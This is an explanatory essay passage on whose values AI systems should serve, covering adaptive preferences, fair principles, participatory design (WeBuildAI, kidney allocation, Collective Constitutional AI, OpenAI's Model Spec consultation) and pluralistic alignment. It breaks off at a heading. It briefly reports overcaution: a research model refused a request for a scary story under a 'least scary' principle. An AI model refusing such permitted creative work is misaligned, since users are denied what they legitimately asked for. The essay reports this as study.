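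Counting only the buyer's preferences makes a system's purpose clear, and it may be enough for a tool that affects nobody else. It is a poor rule for the cameras in Dallas, which the city bought and its staff use, because they also affect people who did neither, such as the man who received a notice about his chimney. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, recommends asking whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

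If everyone affected has standing, though, so does the neighbour who has to look at a meadow every morning. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, warns against automatically counting people's preferences about how others behave. On the street where six households like lawns and four like meadows, there are six lawns and four meadows if each household decides about its own yard. If every household votes on every yard, lawns win all ten votes by six to four. The households' tastes haven't changed, but voting lets those who like lawns control their neighbours' yards as well as their own.

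Measuring how much people care only partly solves the problem. Suppose a meadow gives its owner 8 units of satisfaction and takes half a unit from each neighbour who dislikes it. The meadow produces a net gain of 3 units with 10 such neighbours, but a net loss of 2 with 20. On a busy enough street, the mild annoyance of passers-by would outweigh any gardener's satisfaction. Many philosophers see this as a reason for individual rights, which Gabriel describes as claims that resist being added up in this way.

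The neighbour may still have a claim, but a weaker one than the owner, who pays for the yard, works in it and lives there. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the summary of a talk on algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The neighbour's claim gets stronger if the plants spread under the fence or hide cars at a junction. If she only dislikes how they look, her claim might justify asking the owner to keep a tidy edge, but hardly to remove the meadow.

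The people whose faces a feed ranks are in a different position, because they want an audience and viewers have no obligation to watch. But TikTok's leaked moderation rules took that choice away from viewers by hiding some faces. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) proposes that an AI assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours the AI, the user, the developer or society at the expense of another of these. That test also fits TikTok's feed, because the rules served the company's wish to attract new users at the expense of the people they hid. Deciding what counts as "disproportionate" still requires a view about justice, as the paper acknowledges.

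Whose preferences count can also depend on how a tool is used. A woman who slims her own nose in a selfie is both the user and the subject. When a photographer slims the noses of forty wedding guests, the photographer is the user, but the guests' preferences have the stronger claim.

Letting the majority decide is risky when most people don't notice a harm. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters who are mostly insensitive to antisemitic tropes. A model trained on their pooled judgements will almost certainly do harm. One remedy is to choose more raters from the people most directly affected, partly because they tend to know more about the harm. For a blight score, that would mean including people who have received notices.

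### Wants formed by narrow options

Even a person who clearly has standing may want something only because she has learned not to expect anything better. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A planner who counts only preferences would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. Elster distinguishes deliberately learning to want what one can have from the fox's case, in which failing to reach the grapes changed his taste without his noticing.

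Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) gives a more serious case, that of women in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme taught them more about their situation, they began to demand better. A survey taken before the programme would have recorded little demand for clean water.

A homeowner who has lived for decades under a 12-inch grass limit and has never seen a well-kept prairie garden may sincerely say she wants a lawn. People who have only used a feed ranked by engagement may say they are happy with it. These may be adaptive preferences, shaped by a lack of alternatives, but the homeowner might like lawns anyway, and the others might like their feed. One way to find out is to give people a real alternative for a while and ask again.

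For faces, the problem is more social pressure than missing options. In *Perfect Me* (2018), the philosopher Heather Widdows argues that people increasingly treat beauty as an ethical ideal, so that failing to look thin, firm, smooth and young feels like failing as a person. She told the University of Birmingham that local ideals are converging on one global ideal, leaving fewer alternatives and making the dominant one seem natural. People say "I'm doing it for me", but she thinks their choices are significantly constrained. She told Penaluna in the online magazine Guernica that the ideal is hidden beneath a "language of choice and fun".

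If Widdows is right that beauty standards are converging, agreement between raters in different countries is weaker evidence that a standard suits them all, since their tastes may have been shaped by the same images.

A review of *Perfect Me* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises the book's argument that beauty has become an ethical ideal, but faults it for not engaging with power and privilege. These matter for design because men and women face different demands, and a filter that lightens skin changes some users' appearance more than others'.

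### The charge of paternalism

Discounting what people want can easily become disrespectful. A woman who likes smooth skin in her photographs may reasonably ask why a software company thinks it understands her wishes better than she does. Social influence shapes every taste, including a critic's taste for unretouched faces. If that influence were enough to disqualify a preference, none would count, and the designers would fall back on their own.

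Serene Khader answers part of this objection in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) by setting a narrower test. She is concerned with preferences that are incompatible with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for it, and would probably change under better conditions and on reflection. Starving oneself to look like a filtered picture might meet this test, but liking lipstick does not.

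Khader also denies that people with such preferences have lost the ability to judge for themselves. Many are choosing the best of the poor options they have. A job applicant who retouches her photograph with a photo filter may dislike the standard and still be right that employers reward it. Taking the filter away would leave her worse off unless everyone else lost it too. Khader wants outsiders to discuss such preferences with the people who hold them before trying to change anything.

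Nussbaum's answer is to protect what people are able to do and let them decide whether to do it. Someone who fasts for religious reasons has the option to eat, which a starving person lacks. By analogy, a camera app should make it easy for people to leave their faces unaltered without forcing them to.

Designers can treat a preference as an instruction to follow for the person who gave it, or as evidence for what everyone else should get by default. Much of the dispute eases once they separate these uses. A company that applies a skin-smoothing filter when a woman asks for it has not overruled her by leaving it off by default, even if many people ask for it. The charge of paternalism is stronger when a company removes an option, as TikTok does by limiting filters for under-18s, although restricting children's choices is easier to defend than restricting adults'.

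Asking what people would want if they were fully informed solves only part of the problem. It would help the homeowner who knows nothing about prairie gardens, but a user can know exactly how a filter works and who profits from it and still feel the pressure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when an oppressive environment changes what people want, their new preferences are no more rational than the old ones. They conclude that preferences alone cannot determine which set an AI system should follow.

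### Fair principles

Gabriel accepts that a system needs moral principles as well as preferences, and he looks for fair ways to choose principles that people can accept for different reasons. He rejects trying to find the one true morality and build it in, because reasonable people would still disagree about which morality was true, and doing so would impose some people's values on others.

One approach is to start from principles that already have wide support, such as human rights. These could count against a rule that hides disabled people's videos, but they don't help decide how tall grass should be. Broad agreement can also be shallow. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines that converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed on what these meant and how to apply them. African and South American authors were underrepresented. Hume noticed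 similarly that everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation, but that this agreement disappears when critics discuss particular works.

Another approach borrows John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. Someone who didn't know what she would look like would probably reject TikTok's rule, since it could keep her out of the main feed and benefits other users very little. Someone who didn't know which kind of garden she would own would probably let owners choose, within limits for safety. The thought experiment is less helpful for deciding how much a neighbour's displeasure should count. Its answer also depends on how the designer imagines other people's lives.

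Gabriel's third approach is to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure, with the difficulties that Arrow's theorem describes.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop the idea of fair processes further in *A Matter of Principle?*, arguing that AI systems should follow principles that come out of a fair process. They say that two popular goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. A garden design tool can be helpful, honest and harmless and still have to pick a style. Their more basic objection is that neither goal adequately addresses the need to justify a system to the people it affects.

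In Dallas, this would mean giving a homeowner a reason he could accept, even if he likes old chimneys, for treating a discoloured chimney as blight. Because a score of 2 is not a reason, the city might instead point to a risk of damp, if there is one, or to a decision that residents made together and can reopen.

People also disagree about which processes are fair, so the original dispute can continue as an argument about who gets invited and who sets the agenda. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarizes an article in which Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three current methods: crowdsourcing moral judgements, training on human feedback, and giving a model a written constitution. They argue that none gives a system's morally controversial outputs enough justification or political legitimacy. LaCroix expects no final solution and wants institutions in which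 affected communities can keep contesting decisions. That seems right for tastes, because they change. For example, a standard for front yards that residents freely agreed on in 1990 may suit few of the people who live there now.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align an AI system with standards suited to its social role rather than with preferences. The people with a stake in the system would negotiate these standards. Preferences would still be useful as evidence about those standards.

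They argue that much AI training already works this way. When a company asks raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful, it is asking whether the answer is good of its kind, and a rater can reply honestly without wanting the answer for herself. A rater who dislikes meadows could judge whether someone is looking after one. But raters don't always separate quality from their own preferences. In Mannering and colleagues' experiment, they favoured attractive faces even when asked only about picture quality.

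Negotiating a standard for each role also leaves people with less to agree on. Residents can agree on what an inspection camera is for without agreeing on what a beautiful street looks like. They might decide that it should cover hazards and dumped rubbish but not paint. People who use a camera app could agree that a filter sold as make-up should not change the shape of a nose. Users of a feed and the people who post to it might agree that the company may rank posts by interest but may not mark anyone down for their looks.

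Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their approach contractualist, meaning that a standard gets its authority from fair agreement among the people it governs. More demanding versions require a standard that nobody could reasonably reject, so a single stakeholder can sometimes veto what the majority prefers. In their example, most users would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably refuse.

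Real negotiations are seldom so fair. A platform with a billion users has little reason to bargain with any of them, and a homeowners' association may include no renters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that their proposal depends on political and economic changes as well as technical ones. For cases where people can't reach an agreement, they suggest using the norms people would hypothetically agree on. This would save time, but it has the same weakness as the veil of ignorance.

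The definition of a role can also include old tastes. If a city defines a good inspector as one who keeps up the neighbourhood's appearance, enforcing the lawn standard becomes part of the job again. The proposal works best when people negotiate the role's purpose rather than take it from custom.

### Norms that demean people

A system can accommodate different tastes without accommodating every norm. Gabriel argues that developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices, even those that most of a society supports. Hume made a similar distinction about literature, arguing that readers should overlook outdated fashions such as ruffs and farthingales but need not excuse an old poem that presents cruelty as admirable.

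A system that judges yards, faces or feeds could count preferences about things but exclude those that rank people. A neighbour's dislike of gravel would count, since it insults nobody. A rule that hides wrinkled or disabled people would be excluded because it treats them as unfit to be seen, which is unacceptable however many viewers it satisfies.

Whether a rating ought to count can depend on the reason for it. One neighbour may give a front-yard vegetable plot a low score because he prefers flowers, and another may give it the same score because he associates such plots with immigrants. A company that collects only scores can't distinguish the two, so it has a practical reason to ask at least some raters to explain their ratings.

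Requests to lighten one's own skin are harder to judge. The user may be following fashion or responding to real discrimination, and refusing her would penalize someone whom the preference for lighter skin already harms. Offering lightening as a separate option respects her choice without recommending it to everyone else.

Someone has to decide which norms are demeaning, and that person can be confident and still be wrong. In the same essay, Hume called the Koran a "wild and absurd performance" and said it praised treachery and cruelty. A developer should therefore keep the list of forbidden norms short, publish it, and let the people it restricts challenge it.

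### When everyone gets the same result

Many disputes about taste don't need a single answer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when a system has little effect on other people, little is lost if each party runs its own. Subsidiarity is an old political principle that decisions should rest with the smallest or most local group able to make them. *Do We Need Subsidiarity in Software?* (2025) applies it to the same question and describes earlier work that used it to argue for giving users more control over their feeds.

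But ten households can't each have their own version of the grass strip along their street. A city also needs a single height limit for plants beside a junction, so that drivers can see past every garden. In such cases, the first step is to make the shared decision as small as possible. Plants need to be low near the corner, but that doesn't justify limiting the height of grass in the middle of the block.

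If a shared decision remains, the larger group doesn't have to get everything it wants. The households could plant six tenths of the strip as lawn and the rest as meadow. If they can't divide it, they could take turns or draw lots, with odds weighted by the strength of each side's claim. Broome's account of fairness supports a lottery of this kind when claims conflict and only some can be met. The argument is stronger when software makes the decision for many streets. If a program chooses lawn on all ten thousand streets, the meadow households lose on every one, whereas a weighted lottery would give them meadow on some.

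Lotteries are a bad way to settle questions of safety, such as whether plants at a junction may block drivers' view. In these cases, the losing side may be owed something else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention compensation as one way to make an agreement fair when it can't benefit everyone. A city that cuts the plants could pay for native planting further back from the road.

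## Asking the people affected: participatory methods and their results

Wolf Ruck got Mississauga to rewrite its grass bylaw, but he had to take the city to court first. Participatory specification gives affected people a part in deciding what a system should aim at, ideally before anyone needs a judge. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) sorts such methods by tradition, such as social choice, which aggregates people's preferences, and participatory democracy, which involves citizens in civic decisions. For the people affected, it matters more how much a method lets them decide. A council that is thinking of inspecting yards by camera could ask its residents about any of the following:

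| What residents decide | What the council asks | What it has already settled |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | What should the cameras be for, if the city should have them at all? | Very little |
| The proxy | Which visible signs should count as neglect? | That software will look for neglect |
| The labels | Does this photograph show a neglected yard? | What the software will try to detect |
| The trade-offs | How many mistaken notices are acceptable for each dangerous building found? | The goal and the detector |
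| The wording | Is this notice clear and polite? | Everything except the notice |

Residents who see only the draft notice can make it politer, but they can't object to a rule about chimney paint.

### Models that vote on donated food

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to food pantries, shelters and similar organizations. Staff choose which organization gets each donation. They had been sending 70 percent of donations to 20 percent of the organizations, often for convenience. Choosing the nearest organization saves volunteers time, but many donors are in wealthier areas, so poorer areas can miss out.

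Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, let people connected with the charity decide this trade-off. The 23 participants were three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six donors and six volunteers, one of whom was a couple taking part together. The work went on for a year, and 15 participants completed every individual session. It had five steps:

1. The researchers picked eight factors that people had mentioned in earlier interviews, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the time since an organization's last donation.
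2. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which of the two should get a donation. An algorithm then found the weights for the eight factors that best explained that person's choices.
3. Participants who wanted more control wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor.
4. They compared the two models on 50 new pairs and kept the one that better represented their views. Ten chose the learned model and five their own rules.
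5. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. A Borda count combines the rankings, and a member of staff sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and all but one thought this should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organizations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Each staff member's model therefore had about 15 percent of the votes, and each donor's had less than 2 percent. Nearly everyone, including the donors, ranked donors last or tied for last, because donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

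The researchers ran the combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the ones staff had made. *WeBuildAI* reports these results:

| | Staff | Combined algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organization | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organizations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
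| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Some of the improvement didn't depend on asking anyone. Staff tended to remember organizations they had used recently, so picking recipients at random also spread the donations more evenly, even more so than the participants' algorithm. But the algorithm favoured poorer areas and random choice did not, so the participants' judgements evidently affected who got food. The simulation could not show whether drivers would accept the trips or how recipients would react. The researchers planned to try the system in the field.

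By taking part, the staff also learned that some of their assumptions were wrong. They had thought volunteers cared mainly about travel time, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs equal weight. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave poverty and food access less weight than she did.

How people were asked also affected their answers. One staff member favoured organizations in poor areas when she wrote rules, but when she compared pairs, she thought about daily operations and favoured short trips. She kept the model based on the pairs because it was closer to what mattered in practice. A designer who used only one of these methods might have got her preferences wrong without realizing it.

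### Trade-offs in systems that people use

On 4 December 2014, the United States replaced its algorithm for allocating donor kidneys after more than a decade of debate and planning. *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild*, a Data & Society talk by the researcher David Robinson, describes the process as one of the few real cases of public deliberation over a morally important algorithm.

Robinson tells the story at length in his book *Voices in the Code* (2022). An early proposal ranked patients largely by how many extra years of life a transplant would give them. That would have gained the most years overall, but it favoured younger patients, and people objected at public hearings. The final version uses expected survival mainly for the best 20 percent of kidneys, which it offers first to the 20 percent of patients likely to live longest after a transplant. It also counts waiting time from the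 start of dialysis. Previously the count usually began when a patient joined the list, which penalized people whose doctors referred them late, many of them Black.

Patients and other members of the public helped change what the system optimized, which happens in very few participatory projects. But the process was slow, and transplant professionals had much more influence than patients, few of whom can attend meetings for ten years.

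*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a smaller case, closer to questions of taste, in which residents of Winterthur, Switzerland, awarded grants to cultural projects. Participants reviewed 30 proposals at home, assessed them in groups against shared values and cast individual votes. Together they decided how the algorithm should balance the votes against the shared values. Afterwards, each person received a receipt showing how the algorithm had spent their part of a virtual budget, so someone whose favourite project lost could still see which other projects their votes had helped to fund.

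### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI. In this method, a model compares pairs of answers against a written list of principles, known as a constitution, and is trained on its choices to give answers that fit the principles better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate such a list much more easily than the private judgements of raters.

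In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked the public to write a constitution for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online discussion platform, to vote on rules and propose their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules that the training method could not carry out, which left 275 statements.

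They then looked for statements that people with different views supported. An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. If 99 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, it would score 0.69 and be excluded, even though about 89 percent of people overall supported it. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups would score 0.74 and be included.

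*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this objection, but it protects only the groups the algorithm finds. If 20 wheelchair users voted differently from everyone else on a rule about disability, the algorithm would probably put them in one of the two large groups, where their disagreement would hardly change the score.

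The formula also filters out contested norms. Participants disagreed about whether a chatbot should put the common good or individual liberty first, so it excluded both principles. On the street of six lawn households and four meadow households, a rule that yards should be mown would score zero, and a rule against broken glass would probably score close to one. That would suit a city deciding what its inspectors should enforce, but it wouldn't help a design tool that has to draw either a lawn or a meadow.

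### What the public's model did differently

The public constitution has 75 principles, and about half of its ideas also appear in the constitution Anthropic was using. The public version puts more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and accessibility for people with disabilities. Over half of its principles encourage good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's list focuses more on avoiding bad behaviour.

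Anthropic's list also had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures, but the public's list had none, although the researchers had offered participants a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives. The people who would gain most from such a principle mostly live outside the United States, so they could not vote.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution gave fewer stereotyped answers in all nine categories of a bias test, and the difference was comparatively large for disability. On harmlessness, the researchers report that the model trained on Anthropic's constitution led by 22 Elo points, a barely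 significant difference. But they label the same scores "harmfulness" in their table, so it is unclear which model did better.

Although the public's model took its objective from a sample of Americans, it matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very liberal to very conservative. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the principles about impartiality. The lower match isn't necessarily a failure, since people may prefer a chatbot that keeps out of politics.

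One principle was to choose the "least scary" response. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and the other model wrote it. Most people would presumably agree that a chatbot shouldn't frighten them, but some of them would still want a scary story when they ask for one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a general principle and disagree about how to apply it. They suggest also asking participants to judge particular cases.

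The two models were experiments, but the project had a small effect on a product. According to Anthropic's March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added a principle from this research about respecting disability rights.

### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. By February 2025, the company had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on another exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom lived in the United States.

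Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, explained their rankings, and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking, one of its models, rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

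The 80 percent figure depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec. OpenAI says the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. OpenAI adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary on a software vendor's site, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that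 decision.

The reasons for refusing tailored political content are respectable. Participants judged each request on its own and did not have to consider what would happen if a campaign generated a million messages. But OpenAI did not ask them whether that risk would change their minds, or check the final proposals with them.

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published a follow-up, *CoVal*, with about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had written or rated, covering 986 requests. They also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per request, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the group. One request asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria called for Islamic context and others ruled out moral or religious commentary, but the short version includes neither demand.

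To test the criteria, the researchers had 982 people, including 297 first-time participants from 31 countries, rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores predicted the group's overall order better, matching it for about 75 percent of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues offer the dataset as a way to measure how models differ from what people want, and say its criteria do not represent OpenAI's views.

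In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment, though this was a statement of intent rather than another round of consultation.

### Skin tone in photographs

Photography had a tacit norm for faces long before camera phones. In *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009), the media scholar Lorna Roth describes how photo labs balanced colours with Kodak reference cards that for decades showed a white woman. Dark skin often came out with little detail. According to Roth, Kodak improved its film partly because makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that their products photographed badly.

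Google addressed the digital version of this problem with Real Tone, introduced on the Pixel 6 phone in October 2021. Photographers, cinematographers and colourists known for their pictures of people of colour tested the cameras for Google and told its engineers where skin looked wrong. Google also added many more portraits of people of colour to the pictures it used to train and tune its camera software. The engineers improved face detection, adjusted the automatic white balance and exposure, and reduced the stray light that can make dark skin look washed out.

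Of the cases here, this one is closest to a beauty standard, and its results reached customers immediately. The experts mainly labeled pictures by whether they looked right. They were well placed to notice when a camera had lost the detail in a dark face, which is close to a plain error. How bright a face should look at dusk is more a matter of taste, and phone owners might not share the experts' taste. Google could have tested this by asking people with different skin tones to choose between versions of their own portrait.

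Google wanted a better way to check whether its products worked for everyone. Researchers had often used the Fitzpatrick scale, a set of six skin types that a dermatologist developed to predict how skin reacts to sunlight. In May 2022 Google released the Monk Skin Tone scale, a set of ten tones developed by the Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk.

Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures Are the Most Inclusive?*, asked 2,214 people in the United States to compare skin tone scales. Participants, especially women, people of colour and people with darker skin, found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than Monk's. Monk's ten tones did about as well as a palette of 40 make-up shades from Fenty Beauty and are much easier for annotators to use. The participants helped assess a proxy that someone else had designed.

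A scale is useful only if people apply it consistently. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, using a few professional photographers and a much larger group of trained online annotators. The annotators could reliably match an expert's labels, even in difficult lighting. But annotators from different regions differed systematically in where they placed people on the scale.

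If a company checks its camera using annotators from only one country, that finding means they may agree closely with one another and still label faces differently from people elsewhere. Hiring more annotators from that country wouldn't reveal the difference. Schumann and colleagues recommend using annotators from varied backgrounds and collecting more labels for each picture. Even perfect labels would show only which skin tones the photographs include, not how the people in them want to look.

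*LIVS* (Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-year project in Montreal that gave participants more control by letting them define what generated pictures of public spaces should show. Working with 30 community organizations, the project collected 634 concepts from participants and grouped them into six criteria, such as comfort, safety and invitingness. Annotators then made 37,710 comparisons between generated pictures, which the researchers used to retrain an open image generator. Its pictures matched the annotators' preferences better afterwards, particularly on criteria with many comparisons. The project did not test whether the retrained generator, a research model, would change a real street.

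### Who takes part

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2022) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organization involves people to make a system look legitimate but gives them little influence. The selection of participants is part of the problem.

All but one of the participants in the food project were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a question about education had at least a bachelor's degree. The project did not include the clients who eat the donated food. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for these clients and that most knew nothing about how the food arrived. Staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them instead. The researchers planned to include clients later and to recruit more people from minorities.

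Anthropic's sample was far more representative, but the survey company could not balance it by race. The researchers also excluded people who had not read about or discussed generative AI, after pilot studies without this filter produced poor answers. OpenAI required participants to read English.

Even a representative sample may include very few of the people with the strongest claim, such as Dallas residents who have received a notice. A city that recruits extra people from such a group also has to keep their answers separate so that the majority doesn't outweigh them. The Montreal project tried to reach the people affected through community organizations, although these don't represent everyone.

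### Consultation without power

In a 1969 article, Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation on the fourth rung and counted it as tokenism, because the people consulted cannot make anyone act on what they say. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed recent projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that participation was mostly consultative and that participants seldom influenced a system's purpose or scope.

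In OpenAI's exercise, the company's own reviewers had the final say on every proposal, even though its *Model Spec* (2025) commits it to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour. Anthropic's staff had less discretion after the vote because they used a formula to select the principles, but they still chose the formula and decided what to do with the resulting model.

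Companies can reply that they need a veto because they remain responsible for harm, which is reasonable for rules that could endanger people. A company could commit in advance to adopting whatever passes a published threshold unless it gives a specific safety reason not to. This would also help keep people interested. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations without tangible results cause "participation fatigue".

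The kidney algorithm and the Winterthur grants meet this criticism best because people's input changed systems that were then used. *Power to the People?* (2022), by Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, describes a case that went further. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wanted software that could recognize spoken Māori. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech for it in ten days. Te Hiku built its own tools and kept control of the recordings, so the community did not depend on an outside company to act on its wishes.

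New technical designs don't automatically share power in this way. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) combines models from many contributors, which could give each of them some control over the combined system. But the researchers stress that they assembled and ran it themselves and that it does not implement collective governance.

### Unpaid work

Sloane and colleagues point out that machine learning already depends on a great deal of participation that nobody recognizes as work, such as labelling pictures or solving CAPTCHAs. The photography contest members whose votes trained LAION's beauty predictor are another example.

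The obvious response is to pay participants. Lee and colleagues paid $10 an hour, which was above Pennsylvania's minimum wage of $7.25 but low for helping to design a charity's policy. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* suggests sharing a system's earnings among contributors according to how much each one improves it. One way to calculate this is the Shapley value, which averages the difference a person's contribution makes over every order in which the contributors could join.

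Such a payment rule needs a definition of improvement. If the score is the average user's satisfaction, someone who contributes an unpopular taste may earn nothing, or even lower the score. Paying everyone for their time avoids that problem.

### Who writes the questions

Participants can answer only what the organizers ask. Anthropic's researchers gave participants 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on the company's own constitution. The researchers doubt that this made a material difference, because participants ended up with 275 statements to vote on. But at least nine of the 21 appear in recognizable form among the 75 principles. People might have proposed some of these anyway, since few would need prompting to suggest a rule against endorsing torture.

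In Anthropic's pilot studies, participants who saw no example statements were often confused and proposed rules unrelated to the task. The researchers also removed some clear proposals from the final exercise, such as one that AI should report illegal activity, because changing a constitution could not make the model do that. That reason was accurate, but participants never got to vote on a demand about what the technology should do.

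OpenAI chose the requests and the possible answers, though participants could add their own criteria. Google asked its experts how a phone should photograph dark skin, a question that did not address whether it should alter faces by default. The kidney hearings are the clearest exception, because people could reject the proposed goal and did. Dallas could allow the same at its December 2026 hearing on the cameras by letting residents say which violations the software should stop looking for and whether they want it to score houses at all.

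## Systems that hold more than one standard

Even a well-chosen public panel usually produces one standard for everybody. Pluralistic specification means building a system that represents or serves more than one standard. For example, a garden design tool could draw both a lawn and a meadow and let the owner choose, so its maker would not have to decide which looks better.

### Three forms of pluralism

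Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three forms that pluralism can take in an AI model:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
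- Steerable pluralism: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that somebody specifies, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

On a street where six households prefer lawns and four prefer meadows, an Overton pluralistic tool would show both designs. A steerable tool would draw whichever one the household asked for. A distributional tool would draw a lawn for 60 percent of requests and a meadow for the rest, regardless of who asked.

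Each form of pluralism requires someone to make a decision. Under Overton pluralism, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a range drawn too widely creates false balance by presenting a weak view as equal to a strong one. The makers of a steerable model must decide which perspectives to allow. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels also invite stereotypes, so a request for a "Mexican garden" might always produce cacti and bright tiles.

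Distributional pluralism suits a planner who wants to simulate a survey of residents. It works badly for individual households, because a family that likes meadows would get a lawn six times in ten. It also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Finally, it needs a target population, which is hard to define for a chatbot with users worldwide.

### Whose range, and whose distribution?

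A claim that a model is pluralistic means little unless it specifies whose views the model should match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works published up to 14 October 2026 and found that 29 stated both a pluralistic aim and an explicit human reference, meaning a general population, a country or region, or a social group. Many of the other 41 deal with individuals, invented personas or abstract values, which fall outside the review's categories, so not all of them neglected the question. The reviewers coded each work only once and don't present their collection as a census.

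Only four of the 29 tested whether a model covers the range of reasonable views, and all four used a general population. The collection has no work on whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or social group find reasonable.

Wu and Bodhwani use an invented example to show why the choice of reference matters. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts that half of all people will say yes. The model would score perfectly when tested on the whole population, although it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

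### Choosing the jury

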